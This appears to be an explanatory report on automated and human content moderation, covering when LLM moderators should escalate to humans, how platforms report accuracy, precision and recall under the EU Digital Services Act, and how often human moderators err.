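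Calibration also varies among newer models. Yadav tested 14 frontier models on 56 comments and found expected calibration errors from 0.05 for GPT-5.6-sol to 0.189 for Claude Haiku 4.5, though so few comments allow only a rough comparison. On ordinary traffic, when a much cheaper commercial model gave a comment a 97 percent chance of being toxic, an average of only 49 percent of human raters had called it toxic. Part of that gap may come from real disagreement among the raters, which better calibration against a single correct label would not remove.

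### Predicting when an LLM is wrong

A platform can also train a second model to estimate p. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did this for nine LLMs. Each LLM had to answer a moderation question with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for inconclusive evidence or 3 for an inconclusive definition.

The second model used several signals from that answer. Some came from the probabilities the LLM gave to possible answers, such as the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. The LLM also rated its own confidence, both as a number from 0 to 100 and as a band from very low to very high. Another signal was whether it had answered 2 or 3. The researchers also tried signals from step-by-step reasoning but dropped them because asking for reasoning made the LLMs more confident and their confidence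 less accurate.

To combine the signals, they used ridge regression, which finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

average of (z − w · f − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here f is the list of signals, and z is 1 if the LLM was right and 0 if it was wrong. The last term penalises large weights, which helps because many of the signals measure nearly the same thing. A further step converts the result into a probability that the LLM is right.

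One dataset contained 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each pairing of a text with a label counted as a separate decision, which gave about 900 test cases, 150 of them errors by the LLM. The other dataset contained 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death, injury and war; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content. Its test set had about 300 cases, 45 of them errors.

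On the texts, the combined model cut gpt-4o-mini's escalations from 331 to 148 and its reported cost from $132 to $38, compared with the best single signal. It lowered the cost for all seven LLMs that the researchers tested on text. The video results were mixed:

| LLM | Text, best single signal | Text, combined | Video, best single signal | Video, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | $132 | $38 | $37 | $22 |
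| gpt-4o | $74 | $51 | $40 | $29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $74 | $41 | $80 | $45 |
| Qwen3 14B | $98 | $56 | $36 | $36 |
| Any LLM, no escalation | $127 | $127 | $42 | $42 |

For two of the nine LLMs on video, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the combined model cost more than never escalating at all.

Answers 2 and 3, missing evidence and unclear policy, also suggest who should handle a case. If a silent clip shows someone drinking a brown liquid, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether it is whisky or tea. Bachar and colleagues would send that case to a senior reviewer. If a cartoon character smokes a toy cigarette, the content is clear, but the tobacco policy may not cover it. That case should go to the people who write the policy, since one reviewer's ruling would leave the next reviewer with the same problem. Omitting these two answers made the second model's choices more expensive,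 especially for two Gemini models. The researchers did not report how often the LLMs identified the right cause.

### Do the savings hold up?

The reported costs appear to count each averted error twice. Bachar and colleagues calculate

C = c_mis · (errors trusted) + (c_rev − c_mis) · (errors escalated) + c_rev · (correct answers escalated)

The first term charges the platform only for errors it misses. The second term then credits it c_mis for each error it catches, although the formula never charged it for those errors. Catching an error therefore improves the total by 2c_mis − c_rev, when the real saving is c_mis − c_rev.

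The researchers set the cost of a review at 0.64 times that of an error, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when errors drive customers away. With perfect reviewers, the plain rule is to escalate a decision when the machine's chance of being right is below 1 − 0.64 = 36 percent. The researchers' formula raises that threshold to 1 − 0.64/2 = 68 percent, which favours escalation.

The published accuracy scores imply that about 105 of gpt-4o-mini's 148 escalated texts were real errors. Counting each averted error once raises the cost from $38 to between about $118 and $127. Never escalating costs $127, so most or all of the saving disappears. The best single signal would have cost more than $200, so the combined model still chose cases much better.

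Escalation looks far more attractive if reviews are cheap. If each review cost $0.50 and each error cost $10, the same 148 escalations would cut the total cost from $1,500 to about $525. The paper does test other price ratios, but the results don't follow from its formula. With the same escalations, the cost should only rise as reviews become more expensive, yet for gpt-4o-mini on text the reported cost falls from 78 to 38 before rising to 178.

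### Contested posts

People may disagree about a post even when it is clear which decision would do the least harm. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well a signal finds such posts. AUROC is the chance that the signal ranks a contested post above an uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5.

In Yadav's test of the cheap model on 142,658 comments, the model's confidence scored 0.46. A measure of how undecided its answers were to six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, scored 0.75. But this measure was hardly better than chance at choosing reviews that would save money. When a miss costs five times as much as a wrongful removal, a comment that half of raters call toxic should be removed anyway, so reviewing it saves nothing.

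The six questions also failed to find contested posts in a different collection on hate speech, where they scored 0.52. Wawer and Chudziak (2026) did better on that collection in *Knowing When to Escalate*. They gave each post to five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano, told to emphasise harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. If the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, they treated this as a sign that the post raised a conflict of values. Classifying posts by how the copies agreed or disagreed scored 0.72, compared with 0.61 for one copy's stated confidence. But the method takes five LLM calls per post, and copies of one model may all miss the same thing.

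One moderator's decision on a contested post may not settle much, because another moderator could reasonably decide the opposite. It probably makes more sense to send such posts to a panel or to the people who write the policy.

### Learning to defer

The best cases to escalate are those that people judge better than the machine does, which are not always the ones that are hard for the machine. A moderator who doesn't know a dialect may misjudge 30 percent of posts in it. In the $10 example, a machine that is 88 percent accurate on those posts should decide them itself, even though that is below the usual threshold.

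Learning to defer is a family of methods for training a system to choose when to hand a decision to a person. A survey, *AI, Meet Human* (2024), describes the basic aim as minimising the total of the machine's losses on the cases it decides and people's losses on the cases it hands over.

Reviewers' accuracy can also change during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated people who warm up and then tire. One simulated reviewer started at 90 percent accuracy, reached 100 and eventually fell towards 70. At the costs of $0.50 per review and $10 per error, the escalation threshold would drop from 95 percent at that reviewer's best to 65 percent at the worst. A system that tracked workload outperformed those that assumed constant accuracy, but the tests used image classification and simulated fatigue.

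Deferring to people can help even when the machine is more accurate overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), AI raters checked facts more accurately than human raters. But the results were better than either achieved alone when people, helped by an AI assistant, handled only the cases where the AI rater had low confidence. The researchers did not use separate data to choose the confidence threshold, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

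A model can also pass a decision to a stronger model. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had cheap LLMs compare chatbot answers first and used more expensive ones only when the cheap ones were unsure. On one set of comparisons, this method guaranteed more than 80 percent agreement with people while deciding almost 80 percent of cases.

A system that learns from its reviewers gets feedback only on the decisions they check. If it overestimates the machine's accuracy on one kind of post, it stops escalating those posts and may never get the reviews that would correct the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. In a run of 50,000 queries, 9 correct answers out of 10 reviewed would count as an accuracy of about 16 percent, while 900 out of 1,000 would count as 84 percent. They tested the method on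 maths and medical questions, not moderation.

A platform could instead set aside some moderators to label posts for training. Lykouris and Weng object that this wastes the moderators' time when the main queue is long. Their method puts a post at the front of the queue if its label would teach the system enough, but allows only one such post at a time.

### Letting people choose where a model acts alone

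People can also decide in advance which cases to trust to a model, an approach called conditional delegation. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested it with 240 crowdworkers in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). Most of them searched a set of comments for a word, saw which results the model labeled toxic, and decided whether to trust the model on comments containing that word. The model could then act only on comments that contained a chosen word and that it predicted to be toxic. A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules, which flag every comment containing the word.

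The method doesn't require the model to report its confidence, and it can use words that would be useless as keyword filters. Some participants chose "you" for Wikipedia comments because the model was good at telling an insult from an ordinary form of address. A keyword filter for "you" would have flagged a large share of harmless conversation.

The participants were not moderation experts, but their choices made the model's flags more precise than when it worked alone. Delegation also worked better than keyword rules on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data. The model was much weaker on Reddit comments, which differed from that data, and delegation did no better than keyword rules there. Showing participants the words that most influenced the model helped them work faster but slightly worsened their results on Reddit, possibly because the list led them to choose a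 common swear word that also appears in harmless comments there.

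## How often do automated systems err?

An automated system can judge more than 99.9 percent of posts correctly and still make thousands of mistakes, because it checks so many posts and so few of them break the rules. EU law now requires the largest platforms to publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their systems. The published recall figures range from almost 100 percent to almost zero, at least partly because the platforms measure different things.

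### Ten million posts

Suppose that users upload 10 million posts and 0.2 percent of them, or 20,000, break the rules. A classifier with a recall of 70 percent removes 14,000 of these and leaves 6,000 online. Its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that it removes, is 0.02 percent. Even at this low rate, it wrongly removes 1,996 of the 9,980,000 acceptable posts.

precision = 14,000 / (14,000 + 1,996) = 87.5 percent

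accuracy = (14,000 + 9,978,004) / 10,000,000 = 99.92 percent

One in eight of the classifier's removals is a mistake, and it misses three in ten violations. Its overall accuracy is still close to 100 percent because nearly all of its correct decisions are to leave acceptable posts up, so even a program that removed nothing would be 99.8 percent accurate.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. If violations were ten times rarer, with 2,000 among the 10 million posts, the same classifier would remove 1,400 posts correctly and about 2,000 wrongly. Its precision would fall to 41 percent, although it would distinguish violations from other posts just as well. A platform therefore can't assume that a precision figure for spam, which is common, also holds for threats.

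Recall is much harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, the platform can ask people to judge 1,000 of the removed posts, which gives an answer to within about two percentage points. To estimate recall, it has to find the violations it missed, and in this example only about one in 1,660 of the remaining posts is a violation. A random sample of 10,000 of those posts would contain about six violations. The platform can sample more heavily from posts that look suspicious and adjust for that, but it will still struggle to count violations that none of its systems flag as suspicious.

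### What EU law requires

Under the DSA, online services must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break these indicators down by official EU language.

Platforms used to choose their own indicators. TikTok (2023) judged its automated removals by the outcomes of users' appeals, and Meta later published the share of automatic removals it had reversed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template for data from July 2025 onwards. Platforms must now report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", with separate rows for each moderation system.

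The template has no formulas for these measures. Each platform describes its own method and justifies its choice of indicators. The wording is also easy to misread, because recall depends on violations that the system did not remove.

Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals cannot show whether moderation is accurate. Davy, who used to work on user safety as a data scientist at the design company Canva, gives an example from late 2024, when the number of posts Meta acted against for nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. Users may have posted more nudity, Meta may have become better at finding it, or its software may have started to remove more pictures that were acceptable. Someone has to judge a sample of the removed posts again to find out which.

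The DSA template includes precision and recall, at least for automated removals, although Davy also wrote that the basic reports would probably leave them out. The complaint that nobody has properly defined the measures is still valid.

### The figures for late 2025

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the first reports under the new template from eight large social media platforms. The reports cover July to December 2025. The platforms calculated the accuracy, precision and recall figures themselves.

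The last column below is a check on those figures. If all three describe the same set of items, they determine what share of that set broke the rules:

share violating = (1 − accuracy) / [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The part in square brackets is the number of mistakes (missed violations plus wrongful removals) per violating item. For the ten million posts above, the formula gives the expected 0.2 percent.

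| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | roughly 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
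| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |

The implied shares are rough because the platforms rounded some figures and may have averaged over several systems, but they differ far too much for rounding to be the reason. Facebook's figures fit a calculation over ordinary posts, few of which break the rules. The figures from TikTok, X and Pinterest fit sets in which most items broke the rules, such as posts the platform had already flagged or removed. High recall is much easier to achieve on such a set, so Facebook's recall of 0.52 is not evidence that its software misses more violations than TikTok's.

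Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84. These figures cannot all describe the same set of items, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 0.90 or higher.

YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for user content would mean that its software catches one violation in 667. A program that removed nothing would be about as accurate. This is hard to believe given how much YouTube removes. It reported almost 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in the EU. If even 10 million of those were correct automatic removals, a recall of 0.0015 would imply 6.7 billion violations in six months, or about 14 for each of YouTube's 479 million monthly EU users. YouTube may have calculated recall by dividing its removals by something much larger than the number of violations. Trujillo and colleagues question how anyone should interpret the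 figure but do not explain it.

According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and automated systems dealt with 93.8 percent of the violating content without human review. TikTok also reports a recall of 0.938, so it seems to have calculated recall by dividing its automatic removals by all its removals, which would leave out any violations that nobody found.

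In the ten-million-post example, suppose that moderators find 1,000 of the 6,000 violations that the classifier missed. Recall calculated this way would be 14,000 out of 15,000, or 93 percent, even though the classifier caught only 70 percent of all violations. TikTok could have reached the same number another way, but an implied share of 96 percent also suggests a set made up almost entirely of removed items.

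TikTok's precision is easier to interpret. The company said that 97.6 percent of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The remaining 2.4 percent would amount to about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months.

The new template also makes it difficult to compare a platform's figures over time. TikTok reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2 percent for the first half of 2025. In the second half of the year, removals quadrupled and accuracy fell to 91.8 percent, while the number of EU users rose only from 169 million to 178 million. TikTok presumably changed what it was counting. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, close to the level of the previous six months.

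### Missing languages and conflicting records

The template requires figures for all 24 official EU languages, but only two of the eight platforms, Facebook and Instagram, provided them. X covered seven languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave neither, probably because most of its content is pictures. Trujillo and colleagues say in one passage that LinkedIn gave figures for 22 languages and in another that it gave them by country.

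Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. Belgium has three official languages, so a classifier that worked well in French and badly in Dutch could have a respectable Belgian average. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of its content. This is partly excusable because many snaps contain no words and, under the template, platforms should leave purely visual violations out of the language figures.

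Platforms must also send the EU a record of each moderation decision, including whether they used automation. These records go into a public database, which received 630 million of them from the eight platforms in the second half of 2025. In the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), officials wrote that researchers could now check the database against the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues did so. This is how many actions the platforms recorded for breaches of their own rules, not counting those prompted by outside notices:

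| Platform | In the EU database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

The two sources also conflict on automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled almost all its database entries as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had usually acted on the day the content appeared.

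They caution that a mismatch does not show which source is wrong. Two teams at the same company may count differently or interpret "automated" differently. But calculating an error rate requires the total number of automated decisions, and for several platforms outsiders do not know that number even roughly. Most of the platforms published another round of reports in August 2026, listed in the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

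### Meta's worldwide precision

Meta publishes separate figures for the precision of its moderation worldwide, and released the first in December 2025. According to Davy, independent experts whose report Facebook had commissioned asked for both precision and recall in 2019.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also stated that these mistakes made up less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. Like accuracy, this smaller figure looks reassuring because it counts all posts, and nearly all of them are harmless and would never be considered for removal.

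Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, a combined total of more than half a million a day.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) described a steady rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled false positives. By mid-2026, precision averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

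Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company estimates the precision of its enforcement. Meta samples content it has acted against, in several languages, and people label each item as violating or not. The share they confirm as violating is the estimate. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta acknowledges that the labellers make mistakes and that the measure covers most but not all of its enforcement.

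The labellers apply Meta's rules as Meta interprets them. If the company has taught both its moderators and its labellers to treat a harmless slang word as a threat, the labellers will confirm the removal of posts that use it, and precision will look fine.

For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 in the EU and Instagram 0.97, both higher than the worldwide figures. The EU template covers automated systems, while the worldwide measure combines the decisions of software and moderators, which involve quite different content. In the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software made 19.3 million of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU, and more than half of these automatic removals were for spam. Software made 99 percent of spam removals but only 15 percent of those for bullying and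 11 percent of those for violence and incitement. An average over automated removals therefore mostly reflects spam and nudity, which are probably easier to judge than threats. The worldwide figure also includes many languages and countries outside the EU.

Meta may instead have calculated the EU figure from reversals. According to its previous EU report, Meta reversed 4.1 percent of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram combined. Subtracting that from 100 percent gives 95.9 percent, very close to Facebook's new precision of 0.96. This could easily be a coincidence, but if Meta did use reversals, it counted every mistake it never reversed as a correct decision.

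A platform can raise its precision by removing less content, but it may then miss more violations. Meta became more selective about automated removal in 2025, after announcing in January that it would allow more speech. Its evidence on whether more violations stayed online is prevalence, which it measures by views and says remained stable in most areas.

Prevalence relies on labelled samples too, and Meta has changed how people label them. It reported more nudity and more graphic violence on both platforms in the third quarter of 2025, and more bullying on Facebook, but attributed this largely to changes in reviewers' training and working methods. Then, in March 2026, it announced that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. In those reports, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Meta credits LLMs with finding nudity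 that its other systems had missed. That may well be right, but since AI had also entered the measurement, some of the fall could come from the new way of counting. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, a violation that both overlook disappears from the statistics. (Prevalence of graphic violence rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both platforms over the same months, which Meta put down to events in the world.)

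### Errors by language, dialect and group

An average error rate can hide a classifier's poor performance for some users. In the ten-million-post example, suppose that 5 percent of posts are in one dialect, that violations are as common in it as elsewhere, and that the classifier catches 70 percent of them. Suppose also that half of all wrongful removals are of posts in this dialect, perhaps because the classifier classifies a friendly expression as an insult.

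| | Removed correctly | Removed wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the dialect | 700 | 998 | 41% |
| All other posts | 13,300 | 998 | 93% |
| Total | 14,000 | 1,996 | 87.5% |

Most removals in the dialect are mistakes, and the platform's overall figures are unchanged. Kath and colleagues describe in their survey how older classifiers tend to flag harmless statements about minority groups, which could produce a similar pattern.

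Meta's EU report for the first half of 2025 has the most detailed public figures by language. They show how many automatic removals of Facebook posts Meta later reversed:

| Language | Reversed |
|---|---|
| Slovenian | 5.9% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| French | 15.7% |
| German | 18.5% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Maltese | 24.7% |

Small languages, for which engineers have less training data, did not consistently have higher restoration rates. Maltese had a high rate, but Slovenian, Estonian and Irish all had lower rates than English, and Italian and Spanish had some of the highest. These rates are an uncertain measure of errors. Meta notes that it does not restore every wrongly removed post and that not every restored post was a mistake. A language can also have a low rate because its speakers seldom appeal, or because Meta leaves the harder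 decisions in that language to human reviewers.

All 24 languages also had higher rates than the combined 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram. The combined rate presumably includes a lot of material that hardly anyone contests, so someone who read only that number would greatly underestimate how many disputed decisions the software made about ordinary posts.

The EU's language categories are too broad to reveal a problem with a dialect. German has a single code, whether the writer comes from Hamburg or Vienna, and the 24 languages don't include others that many people in the EU speak, such as Arabic and Turkish. The template asks platforms to describe how errors vary between groups, such as demographic groups, but only "where possible".

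The EU database holds information about decisions but not the posts themselves, so outsiders cannot use it to fill the gap. They can label posts they have collected themselves, as Tonneau and colleagues did for their study of hate speech on Twitter. If software had automatically removed the highest-scoring 3.2 percent of those tweets, its recall for hate speech would have been about 50 percent, similar to Facebook's 52 percent, but its precision would have been below 5 percent, compared with Facebook's 96 percent. Facebook's figure covers every kind of violation, including spam, and Facebook can set much higher thresholds for removal, so the comparison is not a fair test of its software. But it suggests that a platform's overall precision is a poor guide to how well classifiers recognise hate speech.

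The DSA lets approved researchers request platforms' internal data, and Davy suggests using this access to examine measures that platforms do not publish. Measuring precision for each language would not take much work. If a platform's true precision were about 87.5 percent, judging 500 removed posts in a language would estimate it to within three percentage points. All 24 languages would require 12,000 judgments, which at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

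## How often do human moderators err, and does a model's advice help them?

In May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a Facebook video of a politician's speech to parliament. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), he said that conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". Between June and September, Meta's software flagged the post 45 times as a possible violation. Moderators reviewed only two of those flags. One moderator decided that the post broke no rule, and another decided that it broke the rule against inciting violence.

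The video stayed online because the outlet belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives some accounts' posts a further review before removal. Meta's policy specialists cleared the post, then referred it to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that the company had set up to rule on hard cases. The board's decision, *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), cleared it too. The politician had counted himself among the officials he said should hang, he was drawing on a myth about human sacrifice to the Nile, and Pakistani politicians often talk this way. The board had specialists to explain this context, whereas an ordinary moderator may have only seconds to decide. Without cross-check, the vote for removal would presumably have brought the video down.

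### Wrong according to whom?

The moderator who chose removal counts as wrong because people higher up applied the same policy and decided otherwise. Most figures for moderators' accuracy come from similar comparisons, in which an auditor, a senior colleague or a researcher supplies the "correct" answer. This is a reasonable way to check whether a company applies its rules consistently, but it measures agreement with the person whose judgment is treated as correct.

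Two moderators can also agree and both be wrong. In an earlier case about an Urdu-language news report on the Taliban, both reviewers found a violation. Meta reversed the decision after the Oversight Board took up the case, because Meta's rules allow reporting on terrorist organisations. The company could not explain the two mistakes. It told the Board that moderators do not have to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation, so nobody could tell whether these two had misread the post or the rule.

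The final decision against which a moderator is judged can change. Meta's automated and human reviews cleared a documentary about a Pakistani child murderer that 67 users had reported. Meta later decided against the post, and the Oversight Board overturned that decision. A moderator who approved the post would have been judged right at first, wrong after Meta's later decision, and right again after the Board's ruling.

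Some disagreements over moderation come from different thresholds rather than mistakes. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate ‘toxic’ online content* describes a study in which Aviv Barnoy compared how a platform's AI system, its professional moderators and its registered users judged the same real comments. The three groups applied different thresholds. If the moderators' verdicts are treated as correct, a user with a stricter threshold seems to produce many false positives, but the users' verdicts could just as well be the standard.

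### What the measurements show

Published tests of working moderators are rare. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced Snapchat moderators judged English posts from a public research collection. They took 18 seconds per post on average, with individual averages ranging from under 7 seconds to 45. When they saw only the post, their individual accuracy ranged from 73 to 92 percent.

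Those scores are hard to interpret. Crowdworkers supplied most of the "correct" labels, and the researchers point out that platforms normally treat professional moderators as the authority. In addition, 90 percent of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who called every post a violation would have scored 90 percent. Nearly half the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work.

Google's researchers checked moderators' decisions by policy. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, judged 100 comments from each of five groups again, with two researchers working independently and a third settling disagreements:

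| Moderators' verdict | Researchers agreed | Researchers disagreed | Too little context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Violent extremism | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Harassment | 91% | 2% | 7% |
| Election misinformation | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| No violation | 77% | 8% | 15% |

The moderators may well have been right in some of the disputed cases, since they had seen the surrounding conversation and the researchers had not. The last row still matters most, because a low error rate on posts judged acceptable can still mean many missed violations. In one Google queue of users' reports, moderators judged about 90 percent of the reported items acceptable. If 8 percent of those verdicts were wrong, moderators would catch about ten violations and miss about seven in every 100 reports. A sample of 100 comments is too small to support that estimate with any confidence.

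People agree less when the abuse is subtle. Kath and colleagues cite research in which people agreed only moderately about whether implicitly toxic statements were harmful, and a study in which people prone to harsh self-judgment labelled more messages as harmful than others did.

There is less evidence about language. The Snapchat and Google tests both used English, and the only signs of trouble in other languages come from individual cases. Meta has a system for finding its own likely mistakes, but according to the Oversight Board, fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers were assigned to it at the time of the Taliban case, and the system never reached that post. The Snapchat moderators said they were most often unsure because of slang, unfamiliar symbols and missing cultural context. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) proposes using LLMs to give moderators that cultural background when they judge hate speech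 from another country.

None of these studies varied the time allowed per decision, so they do not show how many extra mistakes a tighter quota causes.

### Moderators and models on the same videos

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models that can process both images and text. The researchers work for Zefr, a brand-safety company, which keeps advertisements away from content that advertisers dislike. Platforms' rules allow much of that content. A brewer, for instance, will want to avoid videos made for children.

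The 1,500 videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and covered the same subjects as in Bachar and colleagues' escalation test: drugs and alcohol, death and war, and children's content. Reviewers watched at most the first minute. Models answered yes-or-no questions such as "does the video feature alcohol?", and one yes was enough to put a video in the category. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall:

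F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

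Human review cost about 65 cents per video, and the cheaper Gemini model cost about 2 cents. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed no more than the reviewers did, but it raised roughly 150 false alarms across the whole collection, compared with about 16 for people. GPT-4o instead tended to miss videos, catching only 64 percent of those about death, injury and war, while people caught 96 percent. The human F1 score hardly varied by category.

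Some of the models' mistakes came from single words. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". Newer models have replaced all six and may not make these mistakes.

The test also favours the human reviewers, because the correct answers were their own except where a senior colleague who checked a sample had changed them. Reviewers were therefore marked wrong only when they were overruled, while models had to match the reviewers' judgment. One reviewer did not count a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter as death or injury. All the models did, and the senior colleague agreed with them. If nobody had checked that video, the models would have been marked wrong. The reviewers' F1 of 0.98 probably shows how well careful specialists do with a narrow set of questions, not how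 well moderators do when choosing among a hundred tags at 21 seconds per video.

### Adding people to the ten-million-post example

The classifier in the earlier example flagged 15,996 of 10 million posts, 14,000 of them correctly. Suppose that moderators check every flagged post before removal and are right 90 percent of the time, on violations and acceptable posts alike. They would approve the removal of 12,600 of the violations and about 200 of the 1,996 acceptable posts.

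precision = 12,600 / (12,600 + 200) = 98.4 percent

recall = 12,600 / 20,000 = 63 percent

Precision rises from 87.5 percent, but recall falls from 70 percent because the moderators release 1,400 real violations. The work takes about 267 hours at a minute per post, and would take 81 hours at the Snapchat moderators' average speed.

The gain is smaller than the jump in precision suggests. Moderators who are right 90 percent of the time are only slightly more accurate on this queue than the classifier, whose flags are right 87.5 percent of the time. The moderators prevent about 1,800 wrongful removals but let through 1,400 violations. If a missed violation does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the platform would have done better not to pay for the review. This is why the escalation rule sends only doubtful cases to moderators.

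The calculation also assumes that posts the classifier gets wrong are no harder for people to judge, but often they will be. Among the 0.5 percent of tweets with the highest hate scores, Tonneau and colleagues found that 38 percent were offensive but did not attack a protected group. A hurried moderator could easily mistake these for hate speech too. If moderators correct only half of the classifier's wrongful flags, precision reaches 92.7 percent. If they correct none but still release a tenth of the real violations, it falls to 86.3 percent, below the classifier's precision alone.

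A platform could instead ask for a second opinion whenever a moderator wants to release a flagged post, and release it only if both people agree. That adds about 3,200 reviews, or 53 hours. If the two err independently, precision is 97.3 percent and recall 69.3 percent, so the platform keeps nearly all the benefit and wrongly releases almost no flagged violations. But moderators with the same training and the same unclear rule do not err independently, as the Taliban case showed.

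### When advice helps

Software can also advise a moderator by highlighting words, quoting the relevant rule, giving a score or recommending a verdict. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Moderators seem to do better when a model highlights the words that might break a policy. Thomas and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2, an LLM now several generations old, in a pilot on a live Google queue. Moderators' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in speed. However, the moderators had volunteered for the feature, and the researchers compared two weeks with it to the two weeks before, without a control group. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice or easier posts.

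In the Snapchat experiment, explanations improved only moderators' speed. Moderators decided 1.3 seconds (7.4 percent) faster when the display marked which words named the target and which made the attack. Showing them the text of the rule made no difference, and most said they looked at it only when in doubt. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately attached wrong explanations to some posts, including explanations that labelled acceptable posts as violations. Moderators' accuracy on those posts did not change significantly. Experienced moderators may be fairly resistant to bad advice, at least on material they know. The researchers contrast this with earlier work suggesting that a wrong explanation can change crowdworkers' minds.

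People without that experience do follow bad advice. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the law each post broke. Some saw a single recommendation with a reason, while others saw arguments for and against several laws.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 86.7% correct | 46.0% correct |
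| Arguments for and against | 82.0% correct | 74.0% correct |

Taking these figures at face value, a single recommendation gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time. The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, so the true break-even point may be higher. Plausible mistakes did the most harm; people more often noticed when the AI suggested a law unrelated to the post. Weighing the arguments took longer, a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

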